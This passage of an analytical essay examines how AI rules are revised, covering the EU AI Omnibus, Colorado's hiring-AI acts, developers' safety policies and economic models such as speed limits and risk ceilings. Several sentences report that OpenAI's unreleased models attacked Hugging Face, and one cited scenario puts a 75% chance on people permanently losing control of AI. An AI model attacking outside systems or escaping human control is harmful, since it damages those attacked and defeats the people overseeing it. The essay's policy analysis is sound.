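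The law also clarifies the exemption for systems already on the market. If a company has sold one unit of a given type and model before the duties begin, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties. A vendor could apparently sell a single licence for its hiring tool in November 2027 and then keep selling the same version for years. The exemption was in the Act from the start, but the postponement gives vendors of hiring tools sixteen more months to qualify.

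Lawmakers also rejected or softened some of the Commission's proposals. Under the original Act, a company that sold AI for a sensitive area but concluded that its system was not high-risk had to enter the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty, but the final law keeps it and requires less information. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring firms to ensure that their staff understand AI. The final law still requires firms to take measures to support that understanding, which is a weaker duty than before.

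This last change probably means the Omnibus will save less than the Commission expected. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected savings of up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, was to come from ending the staff-training duty. Postponing the high-risk duties accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

The Commission did not do a full impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and said there were no options that it "could meaningfully" test and compare. But it could have compared its proposal to tie the requirements' start to standards with a fixed start date, which the Council and the Parliament preferred. The Commission also expected no change in the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements would stay the same. That overlooks the people whom AI systems assess during the delay, before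 the requirements apply.

The main change that tightened the rules was a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed the ban, but the Council and the Parliament added it after people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs on a large scale around the turn of the year.

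The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Users break the law only if they intend to make the images. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives December 2026 as the start date, so companies had a little over four months from publication to comply.

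Here revision followed evidence of harm, but it came when the Commission opened the AI Act for other reasons, not through the Act's yearly check of its banned practices. Without that opening, victims might have waited much longer. In March 2026 the Parliament's culture committee complained that the Commission had missed the deadline for the yearly check. It also found serious legal uncertainty about whether the existing bans already covered "nudity applications".

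Some enforcement also became stricter. The Commission's AI Office gained wider powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The loosening mostly affected the rules on uses and products.

### How rights groups and Raposo judged the Omnibus

In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, nine organisations, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, argue that the EU should not have reopened the AI Act at all. They object that machinery law deals with physical safety and may miss other harms, such as software that sets an exhausting pace of work. They also fear the precedent, because companies that see they can weaken a law before it applies may treat the period before the start date as a second chance to lobby.

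The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the same law for nearly the opposite reason. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus mostly moved dates without fixing the design. Standards have to cover fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Few assessment bodies have the expertise to check a product under several laws at once. Raposo concludes that the law "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", except for its ban on intimate images, which Raposo praises because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it.

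That may be too harsh about the dates. A hiring-software vendor now knows when its duties will begin, if it trusts lawmakers not to move the date again. It still does not know exactly what a finished standard will require. The EU reduced uncertainty about timing, left much of the uncertainty about content, and probably increased doubt about whether announced dates will change.

Raposo and the rights groups agree that the process favoured well-resourced companies. Raposo's reason is that complicated rules suit firms with enough lawyers, while the rights groups blame a rushed timetable and too little consultation of public-interest groups.

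The two members of the European Parliament who drafted its report listed the organisations whose input they had used. About sixteen were companies or business associations, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral, and six were advocacy or research groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights. The list does not show whose advice they followed, and businesses disagreed with each other about the trigger. But most of the listed organisations knew more about the cost of complying with the Act than about the harm it might prevent.

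A commentary from Jean Monnet Saar similarly describes the Commission as starting with a political message that Europe needed less regulation, then collecting specific complaints about the Act at workshops and drafting an amendment for each. This method can uncover real defects, but it is much less likely to uncover provisions that are too weak, because people harmed by a faulty system are not invited to workshops and may never learn that the system assessed them.

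### Colorado's two laws

Colorado revised its law twice before any employer had to obey it. Governor Polis signed the 2024 act with a letter expressing reservations and asking legislators to improve the act before it took effect. They failed to agree on amendments in spring 2025, and at a special session that August they agreed only to postpone the act until June 2026.

President Trump added to the pressure on Colorado in December 2025 with an executive order that singled out the state's act. In the order, he claimed that the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. The legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189 in May 2026, a month after the federal court blocked enforcement and about six weeks before the postponed start date.

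The new act kept most of the rights applicants have after a rejection, but it removed duties, such as the risk-management programme, that might have led employers to find a biased tool before it rejected anyone. An applicant who never suspects bias therefore has less protection than under the old act.

Since the 2024 act never applied, nobody could measure its costs or benefits. Legislators had to choose between forecasts, and most of the detailed ones came from businesses that would have to pay for compliance. The one notable piece of new evidence about hiring software was a May 2025 court ruling that let the age-discrimination claim against Workday go ahead, which suggested more risk. The ruling did not establish that the software discriminated, but it gave legislators no reason to think the problem was shrinking.

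The argument over timing has continued under the new act. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce requested a binding delay of at least twelve months in place of the attorney general's promise of lenient enforcement. If Colorado agreed, full enforcement would begin in January 2028 at the earliest, more than three and a half years after Governor Polis signed the first act.

The Chamber has a fair point about the rules, because an employer cannot build a procedure for explaining rejections until it knows what an explanation must contain. A short binding period starting when the attorney general publishes the final rules would deal with that problem. A full year would also give employers a year of lighter duties, and the Chamber does not separate these two benefits in its letter. Employers have another reason to delay because the court's April order concerned the old act and left open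 whether the new one would survive a similar challenge.

### Companies that revise their own rules

AI developers can change their safety policies without a vote, so these policies should adapt to evidence faster than laws do. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, promising to stop training or releasing more capable models if it lacked the safeguards they required. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without a unilateral promise to pause.

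Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, and that governments had not made rules that would bind every developer. The new policy commits the company to publishing a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

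Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that without fixed limits, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's first reason is also hard to call new evidence, since the company knew in 2023 that it had rivals who might not stop. It had more to lose from a pause by the time it revised its policy, which makes this close to a textbook case of time inconsistency.

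Anthropic's reasoning may still be correct. If a pause by one company would let less careful developers take the lead, keeping the promise would have made people less safe. But the company did not say that its models had become less dangerous, and METR's later estimate that they were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that the case for strong safeguards was getting stronger.

Other developers have loosened some rules and tightened others. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise much. It also removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked under that policy. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous abilities. The two companies had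 access to much the same research but reached different conclusions about a similar risk, which suggests that judgement and business strategy matter as much as evidence.

California law now mildly restrains such revisions. A large developer that materially changes its safety policy must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

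### Five-yearly reviews of American air quality limits

Older regimes have a longer record of planned revision. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common air pollutants every five years, with advice from a committee of independent scientists. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits. Cost therefore cannot officially justify a looser limit, though industry can still dispute the science and states can consider cost when they decide how to meet a limit.

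The agency has often missed its deadlines. It completed reviews of particle pollution in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. It set a limit for lead of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%. By then, researchers had known for years that much smaller amounts of lead could harm children's intelligence. Environmental groups had to sue to get both the 1997 particle review and the 2008 lead review.

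When the EPA has changed these limits, it has usually tightened them, because later studies tended to find harm at lower concentrations. Exceptions include the ozone limit, which the agency relaxed in 1979. Politics also affected the reviews. In 2018 the EPA dismissed a panel of experts on particle pollution, and in 2020 it kept the existing limits. After a change of president, it reconsidered that decision, and in 2024 it lowered the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

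*Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation for programmes that both commit to revising their rules and take steps to produce the knowledge they will need. It found few, with the air quality limits among the best examples. Many more laws allow or require a review but don't arrange to collect the evidence it will need.

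The AI Act's yearly check of its banned practices has the first element, but it lacks the legal pressure that made the American reviews happen. An American environmental group can sue the EPA over a missed deadline. In the EU, the Parliament or a member state could in principle sue the Commission for failing to act, but a private group generally could not. Postponing the high-risk duties also weakens the second element. Those duties include keeping records and monitoring how systems perform, so the EU has delayed some of the evidence that future reviews will need.

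Air pollution is easier to review this way than AI. Researchers can measure the same pollutant in hundreds of cities for decades, whereas a study of one AI model may be out of date before it is published. If the regulator stretches a five-year review interval to nine years, the delay could do more harm with AI than with lead.

### Whether the old rules were unworkable

The table lists the main revisions. The last column shows whether the people who made each change cited new evidence about the risk, rather than about the cost of complying.

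| Revision | Direction | Stated reason | Notice to firms | New evidence of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU postpones high-risk duties, July 2026 | Looser | Late standards and authorities | Nine days before the old date, eight months after the proposal | No |
| EU narrows rules on products and machinery, July 2026 | Looser | Overlapping and unclear duties | About two years before the product duties begin | No |
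| EU bans AI-made intimate images, July 2026 | Stricter | Spread of "nudification" tools | About four months | Yes |
| Colorado postpones its act, August 2025 | Looser | Time to agree on amendments | About five months before the old date | No |
| Colorado replaces its act, May 2026 | Looser overall | Burden and breadth of the old act | About seven months before the new duties | No |
| OpenAI allows weaker safeguards if rivals lack them, April 2025 | Looser | Competition | None | No |
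| Google DeepMind adds manipulation, September 2025 | Stricter | Models' growing ability to influence people | None needed, since the rule binds only the company | Partly |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Looser | Rivals would not stop | None | No |
| EPA cuts the limit for lead, 2008 | Stricter | Studies of harm to children | Several years to meet the limit | Yes |

In six of the eight AI revisions, lawmakers or companies loosened a rule they had already made, and none of those six rested on evidence that the risk had fallen. The eight are prominent cases rather than a complete count, and they leave out new laws, such as those on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois, as well as China's practice of adding duties as problems appear. AI regulation as a whole has not become looser in this period.

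The most charitable explanation is that governments had made unworkable rules. A government does not need evidence of lower risk to correct a rule that costs far more than it expected or that nobody can follow. This explains the EU's postponement fairly well. Standards and assessment bodies were missing, so enforcing the duties on time might have punished firms for governments' delays. The Commission also admitted that compliance might cost more than it had first estimated, and many politicians who had supported the original Act voted for the delay.

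It explains the other changes less well. A missing standard justifies delaying a duty until the standard exists, as the Commission's trigger would have done, but it doesn't justify reducing what companies enter in a public database or exempting every later unit of a product because the company sold one before the deadline. In Colorado, legislators removed duties that no employer had tried to meet, so the claim that those duties were unworkable remains untested. Anthropic had a practical problem with its tests, but better tests would not have resolved its worry about rivals.

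Political and commercial pressure probably explains much of the rest. Firms know what a rule will cost them before it applies, and they have a strong incentive to tell lawmakers. Evidence of harm usually comes later, from people who are harder to organise. A rule that lawmakers reopen before it takes effect therefore tends to become looser, even if no one acts improperly. The intimate-image ban is an exception that fits this account, because anyone who used the platform could see the harm and the victims could recognise themselves.

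Europe will soon offer better evidence of why AI rules get delayed. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the high-risk duties begin that December, the postponement will look like a fix for a bad timetable. If the standards are ready and companies still obtain another delay, it will no longer be plausible to blame unworkable rules. A second delay because the standards were late again would be the hardest to interpret, since some of the companies that would benefit from the delay also help write the standards.

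## Economic models of rules that are both adaptive and credible

If lawmakers keep moving the dates when rules take effect for reasons unrelated to risk, firms will stop believing the dates. Economists have studied whether a government could instead choose a rule that changes with the evidence and still want to follow it once the evidence arrives. Such a rule exists in some models, but they leave out the money firms must spend before the rule applies to them.

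### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some of the industries using it by then will be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose people start out 30% sure that the technology is disastrous, and that a disastrous technology would reveal itself at a rate of 20% a year. Their estimate falls to about 14% after five years without a disaster, and to about 5% after ten.

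It is then best to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the industries where it could do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. Firms move too fast if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie in the future. A tax set separately for each industry could slow firms to the right pace. A government that cannot vary the tax by industry could still gain by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

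This model assumes that people learn about a technology's harms equally fast whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2025) finds in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because harms come to light sooner. The case for speed is stronger if users can abandon the technology later. The two models may suit different risks. Employers may have to use a scoring tool on real applicants before anyone finds out that it marks down parents returning to work, but a developer can test whether an AI model is good at breaking into computer systems before releasing it.

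A trial on a limited number of users is a middle course between waiting and full adoption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a developer who is more optimistic about harm than the rest of society, and a regulator who cannot tell how optimistic. A tax on harm works badly in this case, because a developer who expects no harm expects to pay almost no tax. The paper instead proposes that the regulator first decide whether the developer may release the product at once or must test it on a small group, and then use the test results to approve or withdraw it. It mentions Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a test. In the model, this two-stage procedure achieves the best outcome for society even though the regulator never learns what the developer believes. The procedure is known in advance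 and the decision depends on evidence, but it works only if the developer can still withdraw the product.

### A hard limit with no tax below it

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a harder problem for the regulator. A firm develops a technology step by step and cannot undo earlier steps. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm privately learns more about which as it goes. At any given level of confidence, the firm wants to develop the technology further than the regulator does, for instance because other people bear some of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything.

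The regulator can charge the firm according to how far it develops the technology. It cannot wait to charge the full amount until it knows whether the technology was harmful, because a firm that caused a disaster might be unable to pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each scheme of charges by its worst case, which is the regulator's outcome if the firm learns in the most damaging way possible.

By that standard, the best scheme is a fixed fee for starting, no further tax as development proceeds, and a hard quota on development. The regulator sets the quota at the level that would maximise the combined expected benefit to itself and the firm if nobody learned anything more. The fee equals the firm's expected gain from developing up to the quota, on the same assumption.

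A tax on each step would give the firm a reason to stop that is unrelated to danger. Without the tax, a firm that stops early does so because it has learned something discouraging. The firm favors the technology more than the regulator does, so whenever the firm wants to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The quota deals with the opposite case, in which the firm is confident enough to continue but society would need more confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. Suppose each unit of a technology is worth 1 if the technology is good and does 3 units of harm if it is bad, and the firm bears only 1 of those 3. The firm will continue if it thinks the technology is more than 50% likely to be good, while society would want more than 75%. If the firm is 60% confident, it expects to gain 0.2 from each further unit, while the expected loss to society is 0.6.

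For many schemes without a hard quota, Koh and Sanguanmoo work out which way of learning by the firm would harm society most. In this worst case, bad news could arrive at any moment, and each month without it makes the firm just confident enough to develop the technology further. The absence of bad news is real evidence of safety, but too little to justify the risk to society. If the technology is harmful and the bad news comes late, the firm may already have developed it very far. As the possible scale of development grows, society's expected loss can grow without limit. A tax proportional to development may not prevent this, because the same process can make the firm confident enough to pay the tax. A tax that rises steeply enough does prevent it, and a hard quota is the extreme version of such a tax.

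A permanent quota would hold back a technology that turned out to be safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore also consider a regulator that learns as the technology develops, though less than the firm does. The best quota then changes only with the regulator's own beliefs about harm. The regulator should not raise the quota just because a firm says it has become more confident, since the regulator cannot tell a very optimistic firm from a slightly optimistic one. The firm has to produce evidence that changes the regulator's beliefs. Few recent changes to AI rules would meet this test.

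A regulator with a good idea of what firms will learn could do better on average with a scheme that isn't designed for the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in having the regulator use ordinary probabilities for its own learning but assume the worst about the firm's.

### Speed limits

The 2024 quota limits how far a technology may go, whatever the date. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, so the limit also depends on the date. The cap for each date is the level of deployment the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and knew only what it expects to know at that date. Below the cap, the firm may do as it likes and pays nothing. The cap rises faster after good news and stops rising after bad news, but it never falls because nobody can reverse earlier deployment.

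Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under this cap, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had run the technology itself. The result holds whatever extra information the firm might learn and for a wide range of attitudes to risk, provided the firm is at least as keen on the technology as society is. Such a firm goes slower than the cap only if caution is worthwhile for it, and caution is then worthwhile for society too.

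They also prove that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that offers the best such guarantee and is time-consistent. Time-consistency here means that, whatever the firm has done so far, the regulator never has a better rule to switch to. A rule is better if it does at least as well for society whatever the firm knows and wants, and strictly better in some cases. Other rules can fail because the firm hurries or holds back to influence the next rule, because the regulator rules out a danger that the rule was meant to guard against, or because the regulator no longer has a reason to carry out the rule once the technology has advanced.

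The speed limit avoids these problems because the cap on each date is the level the regulator would choose on that date anyway. In this model, the rule is credible because it adapts, whereas a government would find it harder to keep a promise that ignored later evidence.

### An example with three levels

Suppose a firm can deploy a technology at level 0, 1 or 2 in each of two periods and cannot reduce the level later. The technology is good with probability 0.8. The gains and losses per unit are the same as in the example of weak optimism, but they recur in each period. Everyone learns whether the technology is good between the two periods, and later benefits count as much as earlier ones.

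| Deployment | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 at once | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Level 1, then level 2 if the technology is good | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Level 0, then level 2 if the technology is good | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without a rule, the firm deploys everything at once. Starting at level 1 would cost it some first-period profit, and it cares too little about the harm to accept that loss. A first-period cap prevents this.

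The best starting cap depends on how people learn the truth about the technology. The last row of the table assumes that they learn it even if nobody uses the technology. If only use reveals the truth, a regulator that starts at level 0 knows no more in the second period than in the first. Full deployment in the second period would then be worth only 0.4 to society, so the cap should start at 1. If waiting sometimes reveals the truth and level 1 always does, starting at 0 is better than starting at 1 only when waiting reveals it more than two-thirds of the time.

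The regulator has no reason to depart from either cap afterwards. Once the firm is at level 1, another unit would add 1 to society's benefit if the technology is good, so the regulator will want to raise the cap as planned. If the technology is bad, another unit would do 3 more harm, so the regulator will want to keep the cap where it is. A promise to allow level 2 regardless would appear to give the firm more certainty, but the regulator would want to break it on learning that the technology was harmful.

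A tax could also slow the firm down. If the truth can be learned only through use, a tax of between about 0.33 and 0.71 per unit in each period would lead the firm to start at level 1. But to set the tax, the regulator has to know how much of the harm the firm bears. If the firm bore none of it, a tax of 0.5 would no longer stop it from deploying everything at once, while a cap of 1 would work as before.

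### Risk ceilings and development deadlines

Slower deployment can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time but is harder to repair at larger scales. How long this would take for advanced AI is very uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines what a regulator can promise before knowing how long it will take.

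In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. A deadline for each stage of development is meant to keep a foreign rival from overtaking the company. Most of the numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% probability that people permanently lose control of it. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. In surveys of AI researchers, the median probability given for such outcomes has been 5 to 10%.

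The ceiling in the scenario is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet this ceiling, so research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if safety research gets all the computing power, each halving takes about three months at the productivity the scenario implies, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows a delay of 12 months, so development can last 30 months at most. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario implies, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

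Gan also finds a plan that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of that level. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples during the year, so development takes an eighth of the company's capacity instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. At 69%, the plan reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8%. Customers get no service until development finishes in month 30.

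A ceiling used alone limits risk but leaves the delay uncertain. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how a company divides its computing power set the dates of development but leave the risk uncertain. One such rule would limit capability research to 7.7% of computing power and reserve at least 25% for safety. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer operating dangerous models.

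The European Parliament and Council faced a milder version of this choice when they replaced the Commission's trigger for high-risk duties with fixed dates, which left it uncertain whether the standards would be ready.

A risk ceiling may also be hard to keep. Gan assumes that the regulator commits to it before learning how productive safety research is. If the research is a quarter as productive as expected, the regulator would have to hold the company back for more than four years, although a rival could catch up in about a year if the company stopped advancing. Firms might reasonably expect the regulator to raise the ceiling instead. Even if the regulator kept the ceiling, risk that stayed at that level for 30 months would add up to a 77% probability of catastrophe. The probability is much lower in the simulated plans because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

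### What the regulator knows and wants

A cap that follows the regulator's beliefs will be set badly if those beliefs are wrong. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had attacked Hugging Face. A regulator relying on the earlier lack of harm might have raised its cap just before that disclosure.

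Firms often have the best evidence and may not share it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) finds that competition makes it harder for a regulator to get the information it needs. As more firms compete to develop an innovation and its expected benefit grows, they become less likely to persuade the regulator to approve it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap partly avoids this problem because it does not require the firm to reveal anything, but a poorly informed regulator would keep the cap too low or too high.

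A regulator that learns quickly may also change its rules too often. In the simulations in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a regulator that learned by trial and error reduced harm compared with fixed rules that firms could work out how to get around, but it changed its rules more than any other kind of regulator. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since the regulator had little training and its goals did not fully reflect the value of stability. Similarly, the model of the speed limit leaves out any cost to firms from frequent changes to the cap.

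The regulator must also want what is best for society. In the three-level example, a regulator that cared only about the firm's profit would allow level 2 from the start and never want to change its mind. Its rule would be perfectly credible but worth only 0.8 to society. Koh and Sanguanmoo's models do not include industry pressure.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, consider the opposite bias. Their regulator cares about consumers more than profits, so it tends to be too cautious, and it can act only once a product is on the market. They calculate how much freedom a legislature should give it. If the expected harm is small, the legislature should limit the regulator's budget for investigations. If the expected harm is moderate, fines should be higher, but the regulator should not be able to ban a product without proof of harm. If the expected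 harm is large, the regulator should have ample funds, maximum fines and the power to ban a product without proof.

These limits lead the regulator to make good decisions but remove the firm's reason to investigate harm before release. If the expected harm is not large, the regulator will allow a product whose effects are unknown, so discovering harm would only expose the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban such a product. The firm could avoid the ban by revealing exactly how harmful the product is, but the maximum fine would then take all its profit. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a legislature that wants firms to investigate may have to adopt measures, such as limiting fines, that lead to somewhat worse decisions by the regulator later. An adaptive rule that relies on firms for evidence would face the same problem.

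### Capabilities that outsiders cannot see

A regulator can enforce a cap only if it can see whether a firm has exceeded it. AI companies often use models internally for months before release, so a cap on public deployment would miss much of what those models can do, and it would not have restrained the models that attacked Hugging Face.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that secrecy also makes voluntary restraint less likely. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. If the leader gets too far ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low they race, and when it is high enough the leader pauses out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if each company sees its rival's progress only after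 a delay, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

The number of companies a rule covers also matters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies much the same scenario to three competing companies. When they race, they complete the 18-month development path with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend development to 69 months and reduce the probability to about 4%. If only one company followed the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly, so the benefit would be much smaller. A regulator would therefore need reliable information from every leading company, including those reluctant to provide it.

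### Investment before the rule applies

None of these models of AI regulation fully covers the worry of the Denver employer, who may not invest at all because the rules could change. In Gan's models, computing power doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. Figueroa and colleagues' model comes closer, because its firm anticipates what the regulator will do. But the firm divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating harm, so expected regulation changes how it spends the money, not how much. Models of pollution rules have dealt with a related problem, which is that a firm has less reason to look for cheaper ways to comply if the regulator tightens its standard whenever the firm finds one.

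The fixed fee in Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 scheme could further discourage investment because it takes the whole gain the firm expects at the outset. That leaves only the value of what the firm might learn along the way to cover any earlier spending. Their speed limit has no fee but can still deter a firm that has to spend money first.

In the three-level example, suppose the firm must spend 1 on preparation before the first period, keeps half of the technology's benefits and bears none of the harm. Waiting is enough to reveal whether the technology is good. If the firm can start at level 1 and move to level 2 if the technology is good, it expects to earn 1.2 and will invest. Society gains 0.2 after the cost of preparation. But once the firm has spent the money, the regulator would rather set the first cap at 0, because that is worth 1.6 to society instead of 1.2. The firm would then earn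 only 0.8, less than it spent. If it foresees this, it will not invest, and society will gain nothing.

The speed limit still gives the regulator what it wants at each date, but the firm needs a promise that the regulator will later prefer to break. This is the ordinary problem of time inconsistency. The regulator can solve it only by committing to allow level 1 in the first period, though it could still let the second-period cap depend on the evidence.

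How much commitment is worthwhile depends on the sunk cost. If preparation cost less than 0.8, the firm would invest even if it expected a cap of 0, so the regulator could adapt freely. If preparation cost between 0.8 and 1.2, the firm would invest with a guaranteed start at level 1 but not without one. Above 1.2, it would not invest even with that guarantee. An employer that can cancel its scoring tool at the end of the month is in the first position, while a company that must pay for years of clinical trials before selling a medical AI product may well be in the second.

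## Ways of combining commitment and revision

A company that has to run clinical trials before selling a medical AI product wants to know whether it can improve the product later without seeking approval again. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settle this in advance by approving a "predetermined change control plan" together with the product.

Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company would promise to release the new version only if it missed no more fractures than the old one on an agreed set of images. If the new version passed, the company could release it without another application; otherwise,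 patients would keep the old one. Extending the software to find tumours would need a new application because that would be a new purpose.

The requirements stay the same while the product changes, and both sides know beforehand what evidence will count. But they choose the test before anyone has seen the new version, so a retrained model could do well on the agreed images but badly on children, if few of the images show children. Such a plan is also hard to write for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list what the next version will be able to do.

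Few products use the option so far. The FDA approved an early plan in 2020 for software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Most of the more than 1,200 AI devices on its list have no such plan, but many of those devices predate the 2022 law, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that companies distrust the option.

### Delegated powers in the EU AI Act

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within an area already on the list, such as employment, and is at least as risky as the uses already there. AI companions, which China regulated in 2026, don't seem to fit any of these areas, so adding them would probably take a new statute.

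Removing a use is harder, because the Commission has to find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. In 2026, lawmakers also gave the Commission the power to switch off some of the AI Act's duties for products that other safety laws cover, but only where those laws protect people at least as well.

The EU AI Act's clause on the compute threshold for general-purpose models is stronger because it requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example after "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes this as a statutory duty. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk.

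In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 gave the Commission a reason to reconsider the threshold, but it is still 10<sup>25</sup>. More efficient training is a reason to lower it and the growing number of ordinary models above it is a reason to raise it, so it isn't obvious which way it should move. The Commission can avoid that choice by dealing with models one at a time. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, it can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

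These powers have limits that firms can plan around. Besides the three-month veto, *Article 97* of the EU AI Act limits most of the powers to five years from August 2024. The term renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either body can revoke the powers at any time. But Article 97 does not guarantee firms any time to comply once the veto period ends.

Kolt and colleagues criticise the AI Act and other AI frameworks for not specifying what information should prompt a change, and give the high-risk list as an example. Article 7 partly addresses this by listing eleven considerations, including reports of past harm, whether people can opt out of the system's decisions and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. But it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and it never obliges the Commission to add a use to the list, however strong the evidence.

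Kolt and colleagues add that this openness is "not necessarily a defect", because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to miss some. They would also let regulators act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from tests for dangerous abilities. That makes sense for fast-moving harm, but it makes it hard for firms to predict when regulators will act. A partial remedy would be to leave open what kinds of evidence count but specify in advance how the regulator must respond. For example, the rules could require the Commission to publish a reasoned decision within sixty days of any alert from the scientific panel.

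### Yearly reviews in three American states

California, New York and Illinois require officials to review their laws on frontier developers every year, but leave the main decisions to the legislature. California's SB 53, quoted on the state Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, requires the department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

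Certainty is unusually prominent in California's clause. The department must consider whether a developer can tell "before beginning to train or deploy a foundation model" that the law will cover it. The clause also favours simple definitions that outsiders can check, and federal definitions where they suit the law's purposes. These aims are sensible, but they favour training computation over measures that may reflect danger better, such as those that also count computation at the time of use.

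Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final law, the department can only advise. The department stopped accepting public comments at the end of May 2026, so commenters could not raise the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The department can still consider the attack on its own initiative.

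New York's review is broader. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report annually, starting in 2028, on safety incidents and "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" without waiting for the legislature. It could use this power to collect evidence for the next revision, whereas California's department has to rely mostly on what others send it.

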